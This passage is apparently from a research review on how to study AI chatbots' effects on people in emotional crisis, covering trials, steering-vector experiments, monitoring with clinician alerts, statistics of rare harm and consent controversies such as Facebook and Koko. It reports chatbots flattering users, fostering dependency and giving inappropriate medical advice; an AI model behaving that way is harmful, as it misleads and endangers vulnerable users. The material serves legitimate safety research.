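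An assigned topic may also be a weak substitute for real use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial of ChatGPT with the same three kinds of topic. Only 43.1 percent of conversations in the personal group involved emotional support, compared with 9.6 percent in the open-ended group. As the title indicates, this support was better only for people who had chosen it. People who turn to a chatbot in a crisis have made that choice, but participants following a daily reminder may not have.

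Taking the chatbot away is the clearest way to test whether chatbot use causes loneliness. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) randomly assigned AI users to give up AI for either 14 days or one day. Loneliness fell more in the 14-day group, though the difference was small (coefficient −0.099, *p* = 0.028). Participants gave up AI for work as well as for company, so the result does not show which use mattered. They also knew which group they were in and may have expected to feel better. The result could differ for someone who confides only in a chatbot.

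The choice of comparison group can also make the same AI companion look helpful in one trial and inferior in another. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer worked better than texting with an AI companion, but the human pairs had met briefly beforehand.

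### Repeated exposure to relationship-seeking AI

None of these trials varied how strongly a chatbot tried to befriend its user. With the UK AI Security Institute, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, did so in small steps, much as a drug trial compares doses. They used Llama-3.1-70B, an openly downloadable model from Meta that is now several generations old. They changed the numbers the model computes as it writes:

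*h*′ = *h* + λ*v*

Here *h* is the model's internal representation of the text, *v* is a pattern associated with seeking a relationship, and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the chatbot was warm, talked about its own supposed feelings and showed interest in the bond. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Setting λ controls the dose more precisely than a written instruction does, and participants cannot easily override the setting by talking to the chatbot.

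In the main trial, the team assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five doses and had them talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomised whether they discussed emotional matters or UK politics, and whether the chatbot could use earlier chats. A separate group of 1,506 people talked to a chatbot only once and answered questions a month later.

At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at ending the conversations still rose over the month and averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. These versions also made people more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. Attachment was highest with moderately relationship-seeking versions, so a trial that compared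 only the two extremes would have missed the largest effect.

Four weeks of using relationship-seeking AI had no measurable effect on a combined score for depression, anxiety and general wellbeing (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05). People who discussed emotional matters scored slightly worse than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that emotional conversations did no direct harm and that people who discussed politics improved. This comparison is weaker because the team did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

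The narrow interval rules out a large average effect but not serious harm to a few people. If the chatbot had made one participant in 100 worse by a full standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged, the average would have moved by only 0.01 standard deviations.

Kirk and colleagues looked for such a minority by following each person's ratings. In 23 percent of participants, sadness at parting increased while enjoyment of the chatbot declined, a pattern the team treats as a sign of dependency. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking rather than a relationship-avoiding chatbot. The evidence for this estimate is modest. The test was one-sided (*p* = 0.025), so the result is right at the usual threshold for a two-sided test, and random variation in ratings would place some people in this category anyway. The team also notes that its sample came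 from the general population and that vulnerable users may be harmed in ways the trial did not observe.

### Judgements by people who have been suicidal

The volunteers in these trials can show how a reply affects them, but most cannot say how it would seem to someone who is suicidal. In chatbot tests, clinicians usually make that judgment. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), annotators also wrote messages as fictional clients, based on a list of risk factors, and then rated the chatbot's replies. People who have been suicidal can instead judge replies by what they remember of that experience, and researchers can ask them to do so without recreating the crisis.

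*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) analysed Reddit posts about using AI while in distress, then surveyed 202 adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. Some had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Most respondents were already receiving care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was not wanting to burden others. Overall, they ranked honesty above warmth. The more severe a participant's condition, the less they wanted a chatbot to escalate a crisis, for example by directing them to emergency help.

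Clinicians' checklists usually reward that kind of escalation, but the survey suggests why a reply that meets the checklist might fail in practice. If someone is using a chatbot because they feel like a burden, advice to call a friend does not address the reason they haven't called one. A clinician might think of this too, but a survey can show how common the problem is.

The survey cannot show that escalation is wrong. People at greatest risk may know from experience that it goes badly, or they may want to avoid an intervention that would save their lives. Participants were also not in crisis when they answered, and people who were put off chatbots by their first attempt were less likely to be in the sample. Cheng and colleagues' results are another reason for caution, because their participants preferred the replies that made them less willing to mend a relationship. Lived experience is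 therefore better evidence of whether people will accept a reply, and why, than of whether the reply helps them.

*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) surveyed people about a single time they turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, rather than about their general preferences. Respondents described what happened and said whether they had suicidal thoughts or a plan, whether they would use the chatbot again and what they would change. This ties each opinion to a real event, though people may not remember the chatbot's words well.

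The Microsoft project on crisis management aims to recruit more people, about 400, for a one-hour online survey on how chatbots could support someone in acute distress. Clinical psychologists vetted the questions, every page links to mental health resources, and participants can take breaks, skip optional questions or delete their answers and leave. But only those who finish receive the $50 gift card, which gives someone who becomes upset halfway through a reason to continue. The project also accepts people who have known someone in crisis but have not been in one themselves, and it would help to report their answers separately.

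Such surveys could also include an experiment in which researchers show each participant one of several replies to the same written message and ask whether they would have kept talking or admitted to having a plan. Clinicians could rate the same replies, and disagreements between the two groups would show which items on the clinicians' checklists need rethinking.

### From mild to severe distress

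An effect measured in mildly upset people is useful for understanding crises only if greater distress doesn't reverse it. A finding that flattery makes well people more stubborn, for example, would be a useful warning if flattery made suicidal people even more stubborn. But if a chatbot's disagreement helped well people reconsider and made suicidal people close the app, developers who relied on the laboratory result could make their product more dangerous.

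One reason to expect the effect to have the same direction in users in crisis is that the process may be the same. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Someone caught up in a delusion also hears few outside views, and distress seems unlikely to make a further loss of perspective beneficial.

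The main reason for doubt is that severe distress can change how people respond to the same thing. In *Acute Effect of Physical Exercise on Negative Affect in Borderline Personality Disorder*, a pilot study, a sad film clip meant to upset participants had a much smaller effect than is typical (*d* = 0.46). Eighteen people felt worse, while ten reported no change or felt less negative. Responses to comfort vary too. *Lost or fond?* found that the effect of nostalgia on recovery from induced sadness depended on how insecure people were in their relationships. Neither study involved a chatbot, but both make it risky to assume that a reply that calms a typical volunteer will calm someone in crisis.

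Researchers can test part of this by measuring participants' existing distress before they randomise the replies. They can then estimate whether the effect changes with distress:

outcome = α + β₁ × reply + β₂ × distress + β₃ × (reply × distress) + error

Here "reply" is 1 for one kind of reply and 0 for the other. The effect of the reply at a given level of distress is β₁ + β₃ × distress. Suppose a gently challenging reply, compared with an agreeable one, increases people's willingness to contact someone they trust by 8 points at a distress score of 0, 6 points at 5 and 4 points at 10. If the trend continued in a straight line, the benefit would disappear at 20, and at 25 the reply would reduce willingness by 2 points. But the effect could also level off at 4 points, and researchers could not tell which was true from a study with nobody above 10.

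Studies that test whether an effect differs between more and less distressed volunteers need many participants. If researchers split a sample in half by distress, the margin of error for the difference between the two effects is twice that for the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many people as detecting the overall effect itself. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, the margin for willingness to repair the relationship was about 0.27 points, so the margin for a difference between halves would be about 0.53, which is larger than the overall effect of 0.49. The team concludes from its tests of personal traits that almost anyone can be susceptible, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a trait that made the effect on repair twice as large in one half of the participants as in the other.

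*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to the companion app Replika or a comparison activity without AI, and set out to test whether lonely people and those with mental health struggles were more affected. Kirk and colleagues measured depression and anxiety before their trial, so they could check whether relationship-seeking AI affected the most distressed participants differently. A difference between more and less distressed participants might not be due to distress itself, because distressed people may also be younger, more isolated or taking medication, and any of these could change how they respond. Randomising both the induced mood and the reply would isolate the effect of mood, but only over the mild range that a film clip can produce.

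Even a very large study of this kind would have few or no participants at the highest levels of distress, because researchers like Wang screen out people in acute crisis. Acute crisis may also differ in kind from milder distress. A person with a plan to die differs from a volunteer who has watched a sad film in more than degree of sadness, and psychosis can change what a person takes a reply to mean. If an effect stayed the same from no distress to moderate distress, it would be more reasonable to expect the same effect in a crisis. If it shrank or reversed, researchers would have a strong reason not to apply the laboratory result to people at risk without studying them directly.

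## Trials and monitored studies with people already at risk

Researchers can study people at risk without inducing distress by enrolling those who are already depressed, anxious or suicidal. Participants use a chatbot with protection that ordinary users lack, such as a clinician who telephones them after receiving an alert. They should be safer than they would be alone with a chatbot.

Even people in acute danger can take part in trials. *A Suicide Prevention Digital Technology for Individuals Experiencing an Acute Suicide Crisis* describes Jaspr, a tablet app that helps suicidal patients in emergency departments record their risk and make a safety plan, which their clinician then reviews. A pilot trial compared 14 patients who used Jaspr with 17 who received usual care. Such trials are rare. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide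 risk assessment?*, found 11 eligible studies, of which only the Jaspr pilot was a randomised trial. Most clinical evidence on chatbots comes from trials of treatments for depression or anxiety.

### Treatment trials

The best known trial tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports on 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team gave Therabot to 106 of them for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group. The chatbot ran on Falcon and Llama 2, open models now several generations old.

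Staff supervised the conversations with Therabot. Awesome Capital's *Mental Health AI Chatbot Rivals Human* (2025), a reposted news report, reports 15 interventions for safety, for example after someone expressed suicidal thoughts, and another 13 because Therabot had replied inappropriately, for instance with medical advice. An intervention does not necessarily mean someone was injured, and one person could account for several of the 28. The waiting list has no comparable figure because its members had no conversations for staff to read. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Heinz stresses how much work remains before generative AI can treat people.

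*Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (JAMA Network Open, 2026), a larger trial, randomly assigned 995 Israeli university students to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, to face-to-face group therapy or to a waiting list. According to The Washington Times (2026), the trial ran from April to October 2025, and students who used Kai did better on depression, anxiety, well-being and life satisfaction than either of the other groups. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ significantly. The press release on EurekAlert! says Kai's users also had a human support team on call day and night, with an alert when the system detected acute distress. The results may therefore not apply to a chatbot without such a team.

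Safety measures can also keep the generative model out of the conversations researchers need to study. For *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025) gave 160 adults one of two versions of the Woebot app for two weeks in late 2023, one using OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and the other following fixed rules. The team, all from the company that makes Woebot, reported no serious adverse events. They also read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the app's safety rules, though one told a hungover user that drinking can mean having a good time. But a classifier screened every message first, and if it detected a clear intent to cause harm, the app offered a list of helplines and did not send the message to the generative model. The trial therefore shows that a company can largely keep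 a model away from people in crisis, but not how the model would have answered them.

A report of no adverse events is weak evidence of safety unless the researchers looked for them. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies and found that few monitored adverse events systematically and that most procedures for referring people in crisis were underdeveloped.

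### Who the trials leave out

Studies often exclude the people whose treatment by chatbots is most in doubt. Campellone and colleagues excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past 12 months or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent. Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, used stricter criteria in a pilot run by Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH. They excluded anyone who reported any suicidal or self-harm thoughts in the past two weeks, as well as people with serious mental illness and people in psychotherapy.

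Of 3,406 people who completed the pilot's screening in late 2025, 184 were eligible and 125 enrolled. Most of the others failed on criteria other than the rule on suicidal thoughts, such as living in the wrong state or having symptoms that were too mild. The screening form stopped at the first failed criterion, so nobody can tell how many people that rule would have removed.

In the pilot, ten participants triggered a safety alert, five of them for possible harm to themselves, and a clinician read each transcript within two hours. Those five had mentioned death in another context or a risk factor such as feeling like a burden, but none had expressed suicidal thoughts, and the clinicians did not phone anyone. Graupensperger and colleagues showed that staff could review alerts quickly, but they could not test how the chatbot or the staff would respond to someone who was suicidal.

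The team found that symptoms fell most among people who started with the worst ones. The same pattern could have appeared without the chatbot, because the most distressed people have the most room to improve, and the pilot had no comparison group. The finding therefore does not establish that the chatbot would help people in greater distress even more.

Such rules are reasonable for an untested app. They become a problem once the app is on sale, because suicidal people use it and the trial its maker cites included none of them.

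### Screening, alerts and calls in the Sona study

In *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026) kept suicidal participants in the study and had clinicians call them. They recruited two separate groups of US adults online to use Sona, a mental health chatbot. The work was part of a parent study that an IRB had ruled exempt from full review. The second group had to have at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, so that enough people would mention suicidal thoughts to test the system.

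Before using Sona, each person filled in the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Its last item is about how often they have had thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Any answer above "not at all" produced a message with crisis resources and an alert to the clinical team. The first available clinician telephoned and asked the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ), four questions about recent suicidal thoughts and past attempts. If the person answered yes to any of them, the clinician asked a fifth question, whether they were having thoughts of killing themselves right now. The clinician then assessed the danger further and helped the person write a safety plan. If nobody answered the call, the team emailed resources and tried up to three more times over three days.

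In the second group, the team added text messages and a check on the conversations. After each conversation, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 read the transcript and sent an alert if it found evidence of suicidal thoughts or a danger of harm.

| | First group (April 2026) | Second group (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| Positive at first screening | 81 (13 percent) | 133 (20.5 percent) |
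| People with at least one alert | 81 | 172 over 30 days |
| Average time from alert to first attempt at contact | 11.2 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| People reached | 25 of 81 (31 percent) | 73 of 172 (42.4 percent) |

The team responded quickly, although it could calculate the time for only 91 of the second group's 284 alerts. Reaching people was much harder. The team reached a larger share of people in the second group, but this does not show that text messages worked, because many people in that group had several alerts and so several chances to respond. The team made contact after 98 of the 284 alerts, or 35 percent, only slightly better than the first group's 31 percent.

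Of the 56 people in the first group whom the calls did not reach, 48 talked to Sona again, and they had 444 further conversations. Some may have avoided the clinician on purpose. Glasner and colleagues suggest that future studies try asking follow-up questions in the chat, which seems sensible since most people who missed the calls kept using it.

The most serious case involved a participant who screened positive at the start but did not respond to calls, emails or texts. A month later the participant screened positive again and answered by text, reporting current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans. The clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and police visited. The participant denied any intent and did not go to hospital. Of the 75 people across both groups who completed the ASQ, only this participant reported thoughts of suicide at that moment. It is not known how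 many similar cases there were among those who never answered.

Timing also limited the protection. Claude read a transcript only after the conversation had ended, so a clinician could not prevent a harmful reply from reaching the user. Clinicians worked around the clock on weekdays but not at weekends. The team could schedule questionnaires for weekdays, but a user could have a crisis at any time, and eight of the 50 alerts from conversations arrived at weekends.

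The transcript check caught all 58 conversations with active suicidal thoughts in an outside benchmark and raised two false alarms in 309 conversations without them. The team also found no missed cases in participants' conversations, but searched only those of people who had already screened positive or triggered an alert. The false-negative rate among everyone else is therefore unknown.

Sona also provides evidence against excluding people who are in treatment, which Kuta (2026) did in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* to reduce the risk of distress. Of the people Sona's clinicians reached, 72 percent in the first group and 60 percent in the second were already receiving mental health care, so Kuta's rule would have excluded many of them.

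### When rescue changes the result

Researchers who find a participant in danger have to help, but their help changes what happens next. Sona's screening, messages and calls may each have prevented harm that would have occurred with the chatbot alone. Of the 83 people in the second group who screened positive and completed the follow-up, 54 percent no longer reported such thoughts after 30 days. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether the chatbot, the clinicians or the passage of time caused the improvement.

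Randomisation does not remove this problem, because one chatbot may lead to more rescues than another. Suppose two chatbots each have 1,000 users at risk. Chatbot A is more dangerous, but its users confide in it more. Of the people who would otherwise attempt suicide, 80 percent of A's users and 20 percent of B's disclose their thoughts first. A clinician calls those who disclose, which prevents half of their attempts.

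| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts without any monitoring | 30 | 20 |
| Of these people, those who disclose first | 24 | 4 |
| Attempts that calls prevent | 12 | 2 |
| Attempts the trial records | 18 | 18 |

The chatbots would appear equally safe in the trial, although A would cause 50% more attempts than B in ordinary use. Counting each rescue as a bad outcome would only partly solve this, because clinicians also call people who would never have made an attempt. A chatbot that encouraged people to be honest would therefore look worse. Researchers can at least use the same threshold for intervening in both groups, keep the clinicians from knowing which chatbot a person has, and report rescues and attempts separately.

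Telling participants that someone may contact them can also change what they say. Sona told participants before screening that someone might telephone if their answers raised concern. Glasner and colleagues think this may have led some to hide suicidal thoughts. Even with the notice, several of the seven people the team interviewed were surprised by the call, including some who remembered being told. They mostly welcomed it, but all the quoted interviews about calls come from people who had answered one.

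Monitored trials should still include rescue, but they therefore estimate the effect of a chatbot with clinicians behind it, which is safer than what most people use. Finding harm even under those conditions is a serious warning, while finding none is weaker evidence that the same chatbot is safe when used alone.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

A well-run trial can still be far too small to detect a serious but rare harm. If none of the 106 people given Therabot had suffered a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as 2.8 percent, by the rule of three. If the chatbot seriously harmed one user in 100, a group of 106 would include no cases about a third of the time. Among a million users at risk, that rate would mean 10,000 people seriously harmed.

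Comparing two rates takes many more participants than ruling out a high one. The usual approximation for the number needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of harm in the two groups. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. The table applies the formula to a case where one chatbot doubles the rate of harm.

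| Rate with one chatbot | Rate with the other | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.2 percent | about 23,500 |
| 1 percent | 2 percent | about 2,300 |
| 10 percent | 20 percent | about 200 |

Detecting a rise in the rate of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 percent would take about 47,000 people in all, more than 200 times as many as the Therabot trial enrolled. Excluding suicidal people makes the participants safer, but it also lowers the expected rate of harm, so the trial needs even more people to show whether the chatbot is safe. Enrolling people at high risk reduces the number needed, which is the statistical case for including them.

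### What to compare the chatbot with

The effect a trial measures depends on what the chatbot is compared with. In a waiting-list trial, one group gets the chatbot immediately and the other gets it later. This suits an early trial because everyone eventually gets the chatbot, but people who know they are waiting may behave differently. They may put off seeking other help, which would make the chatbot look more effective, or talk to ChatGPT in the meantime, which would hide some of the chatbot's effect. A suicidal person also cannot safely be left to wait, so a trial with people at risk would have to give both groups ordinary care.

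An active comparison gives everyone something to use. Kuta assigned 147 adults to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, ChatGPT (then running mainly on GPT-4o), or questionnaires alone. Over three weeks, depression scores fell by 0.47 standard deviations more with the therapy chatbot than with questionnaires alone, and by 0.44 more with ChatGPT. The two chatbots did not differ significantly. Without the ChatGPT group, readers might have credited the therapy chatbot's result to its therapeutic design. But the groups had only 44, 60 and 43 people, so the chatbots could still differ by an amount that matters.

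An active comparison also makes it easier to keep participants from knowing which version they have. In the Woebot trial, 66 percent of people with the generative version identified it correctly, compared with 34 percent of those with the rule-based version. If everyone guessed one or the other, about two-thirds of each group believed they had the generative version, so expectations probably did not favour either group. But two chatbots may share a fault, and if both encourage dependence equally, comparing them will show no difference in dependence.

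A health service that plans to offer a chatbot at all its clinics could introduce it one clinic at a time, in random order, and use the clinics still waiting as the comparison. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, is easier to accept politically because no clinic misses out, but researchers have to separate the chatbot's effect from everything else that changes during the rollout. Companies also update their models so often that the last clinics might receive a different chatbot from the first.

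Randomising clinics also takes more patients than randomising individuals, because patients at the same clinic tend to resemble one another. In the simplest such trial, researchers multiply the sample size by:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinic and ρ measures how alike they are. With 100 patients per clinic and a ρ of only 0.02, the trial needs almost three times as many people.

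All these designs test a whole product. If people do worse with it, researchers cannot tell from the trial which of several hundred replies was responsible. They have to vary individual replies to find out.

### Randomising the reply to a disclosure

Ethics boards could allow researchers to randomly assign suicidal people to receive one of two replies, provided that clinicians consider both acceptable. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reported a trial of this kind, run before chatbots such as ChatGPT existed. It took place on Koko, an anonymous app where people posted about their troubles and other users replied. Morris had co-founded the company, and Nock is the psychologist who chaired Harvard's IRB.

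Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of its app. The versions were identical until a classifier, sometimes with human moderators, flagged a post as showing a crisis. This happened to 1,580 people, who all saw a list of crisis services. In the treatment version, users then said how likely they were to use one, and 21.8 percent answered "very likely". The rest chose what stood in the way, and the app responded to that concern. The most common reason was that they just wanted to chat, followed by a fear that someone would call the police. People with that fear read that helplines send emergency services in fewer than one percent of cases.

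About half a day later, the app asked people whether they had tried any of the services:

| People counted | Asked about barriers | List of services only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who answered the follow-up | 48.9 percent of 325 | 39.8 percent of 327 | 1.23 |
| Everyone in crisis, counting silence as "no" | 20.5 percent of 775 | 16.1 percent of 805 | 1.27 |

The paper gives the second ratio as 1.20, but its percentages produce 1.27. The error slightly understates the result and does not change the conclusion. The low response to the follow-up is a greater concern, since only 41.3 percent of people answered and those at high risk were somewhat less likely to do so. Nobody checked whether the people who reported using a service had used one. The trial also tested asking about barriers together with the information that followed, so it cannot separate their effects.

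A Dutch helpline tried to build on this result. In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) recruited visitors who were taking a test for suicidal thoughts on the helpline's website. Visitors consented before the trial, and the team randomised 1,222 who had severe suicidal thoughts and were not already very likely to contact the helpline. Everyone chose from a list of barriers to making contact. Half then read general advice, and the other half read a message about their chosen barrier, with quotations from counsellors and a person who had sought help.

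Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1 percent of those who read the tailored message followed the link to the helpline, compared with 35.7 percent of those who read general advice. The difference could easily be due to chance. In the trial's protocol, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2023) had planned for a gain of ten percentage points, based on the Koko result. The final figures are compatible with effects from a loss of about nine points to a gain of four, so a ten-point gain is unlikely in this setting.

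The Dutch trial contradicts the Koko result less directly than it seems to. Both of its groups answered the question about barriers, so if the question itself helps, both benefited. The trial also counted clicks within minutes, while the Koko study asked about the following hours. Whether a chatbot should ask about barriers therefore remains open, and Nepal and colleagues found that current chatbots rarely do.

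### How such a trial could work

A new trial could settle that point. Researchers would recruit adults who already use a chatbot and explain, while they are well enough to decide whether to take part, that the chatbot may respond in one of two ways if they ever mention suicidal thoughts. If a participant did mention them, software would choose the response at random. Both responses would acknowledge what the person had written and recommend the same crisis service, but only one would also ask what might make it hard to contact the service, and respond to the answer.

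Each person would keep getting the same kind of reply for the rest of the trial, since someone who was asked about barriers in one crisis may remember it in the next. Anyone who appeared to be in immediate danger would go straight to a clinician, whichever group they were in. The main outcome would be contact with a crisis service within 24 hours, which the service would confirm if the participant had agreed to that.

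If the effect matched Koko's among everyone in crisis, a rise from 16.1 to 20.5 percent, the formula gives about 1,230 people per group. Sona's second group produced 50 alerts in a month from 650 people's conversations. At that rate, researchers would need about 32,000 similar volunteers for a month to find 2,460 who disclose suicidal thoughts, or more if some of the alerts came from the same person. A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many, but a university working alone would struggle to.

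Assigning replies at random is fair only while informed clinicians disagree about which reply is better, a condition that ethicists call equipoise. That condition holds here because asking what stops someone from getting help might lead them to accept support, or it might delay a call and give them reasons not to make it. It is also uncertain whether a chatbot should continue a conversation after a disclosure. *Barriers and Facilitators to the Use of Large Language Model-Based Conversational Agents* cites evidence that safety features have harmed users by ending conversations at critical moments. However, a trial could not include a reply that agrees with a user's hopelessness, because no clinician would defend it.

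A well-intentioned reply can still be unsafe. The Mental Elf describes a trial of nearly 19,000 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts. The trial randomly assigned them to usual care alone, or to usual care plus either regular outreach or an online programme that taught skills for coping with emotion. Outreach made no clear difference, but people offered the online programme harmed themselves at a rate about 29 percent higher than those given usual care alone. Few clinicians would have predicted this increase, and a trial without a comparison group would not have revealed it.

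### When to stop and what to count

Because either reply could turn out to be harmful, an independent board should examine the results during the trial and be able to end it. Researchers set the stopping rules in advance because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. Testing for a difference five times at the usual 5 percent level raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 14 percent. Boards therefore require stronger evidence to stop early for a benefit, but they often accept weaker evidence of harm.

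When events are rare, even a careful stopping rule leaves the board with a hard judgement. Suppose eight participants attempt suicide, and seven of them had received the new reply, which asks about barriers. If the replies were equally safe, seven or more of the eight would come from the new reply's group about 3.5 percent of the time. The board would have to decide from eight cases whether to stop the trial. Stopping might protect the next participant, but it might also discard a reply that would have helped many others.

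Because attempts are rare, most trials measure substitute outcomes, and the Dutch trial shows the danger of choosing one that is too easy to change. People who read the tailored message rated themselves more likely to contact the helpline later, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, but they were no more likely to follow the link. If the trial had measured only intentions, the message would have appeared to work. Clicks are better evidence but still a substitute, because someone can open the page and never call, or call and feel worse.

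The outpatient trial followed people for 18 months and measured the time until they first harmed themselves, fatally or not. A chatbot trial could do the same if participants agreed to let researchers check their medical records. With 1,230 people in each group, it would have a good chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of attempts from 2 to 4 percent. Detecting a doubling from 0.5 to 1 percent would take nearly 4,700 people per group.

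## Consent, and experiments on users who were not asked

An online service can easily experiment on more people than a clinical trial could enroll. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their News Feeds without asking any of them first.

### Facebook's emotional contagion study

Facebook tested whether emotions spread between friends through text alone. *Unexpected expectations* (Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler, 2019) describes a second aim, to test the claim that other people's cheerful posts make users unhappy. For one group, software hid some of the friends' posts that contained a positive word, and for another it hid some that contained a negative word. Each of these posts had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being hidden each time the user loaded the feed, though it stayed visible on the friend's own page. For two control groups, the software hid posts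 at random.

When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in users' own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one word in 1,000, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. These changes are tiny and may not reflect mood, since someone with a gloomy feed might feel that a cheerful post would be out of place. The study also didn't measure whether people who were already depressed reacted more strongly than others.

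Users did not know about the experiment. The published paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent, but critics pointed out that the policy in force that week did not mention research. Two of the three researchers had been at Cornell University, whose IRB decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. After the outcry, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which accepted that Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule but raised the concern that the company may not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting users opt out.

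The law professor James Grimmelmann argues on his blog, The Laboratorium (2015), that "IRB laundering" endangers the whole system of review. He uses the term for cases where a university, which must follow the rules, avoids both review and consent by leaving enough of the work to a company that need not follow them.

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and 32 colleagues defended Facebook's mood study. According to Gizmodo's *Bioethicists Defend Facebook's Controversial Mood Study*, they warned that the kind of criticism it received would drive experiments underground, and argued that Facebook's software filters everybody's feed all the time. In a 2015 piece for Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, Meyer describes a more general argument she made with Christopher Chabris. The public objects mainly when a company tries a change on half its users, even though imposing the change untested on everyone exposes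 more people to it. She calls this the A/B illusion, after the A/B test, in which a company randomly shows users one of two versions of a product.

Her later experiments support the claim about public opinion. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* reports that many participants who read about an A/B test complained that nobody had asked for consent. Fewer than 1 percent made that complaint when the leader in the story imposed one of the tested policies on everyone. *Critical Condition* disputes the interpretation, finding that people dislike a corporate experiment no more than they dislike the worst policy in it.

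Meyer's argument works best when a company might reasonably have launched either version. It fits the Facebook study less well, because the study hid friends' good news to produce an effect, not to test a serious proposal for a better feed. Likewise, a chatbot company that compares two careful replies to a suicidal message has a much stronger case than one that makes a reply colder to see what happens.

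### AI-written replies on Koko

Koko, the peer-support service behind the trial that asked people what kept them from calling a helpline, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 in October 2022. Volunteers answering someone's post could have the model draft a reply, then edit, send or reject it. The test involved about 4,000 people and 30,000 messages. Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter in January 2023 that recipients had rated the AI-assisted messages significantly higher than purely human ones, and that response times had halved.

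According to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023), recipients saw a line saying the reply was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", but the line did not explain what the bot had done. Edwards reports in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that the service's welcome message promised to connect users with "real people who truly get you".

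Morris also tweeted that the messages stopped working once people learned a machine had helped to write them. Readers took this to mean that Koko had deceived its users. Morris explains in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users* that "people" meant himself and his team, and that users had known about the bot from the start. If so, users had more notice than the tweet implied, but the tweet's most quoted finding describes the impressions of Koko's staff. The higher ratings are weak evidence too, because volunteers chose when to use the draft and may have used it for the easier posts.

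Koko had no IRB approval for the test. Edwards reports that Morris said it would be exempt from consent rules because he did not plan to publish it, and *Discord's Kokobot Triggers an Ethics Controversy* adds that he relied on users having opted in anonymously. A plan not to publish does not settle whether something is research under the federal rules. Koko's better legal argument was that those rules did not apply to a privately run test.

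The psychiatrist John Torous told Gizmodo that anyone who goes beyond the standard of care should disclose more than usual, because people looking for mental health support are vulnerable. He also complained that companies seldom publish failed experiments, so others cannot learn from them. Morris did make this one public, but the reaction gave other companies a reason to keep quiet about theirs.

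### At-risk users in "nonhuman subjects research"

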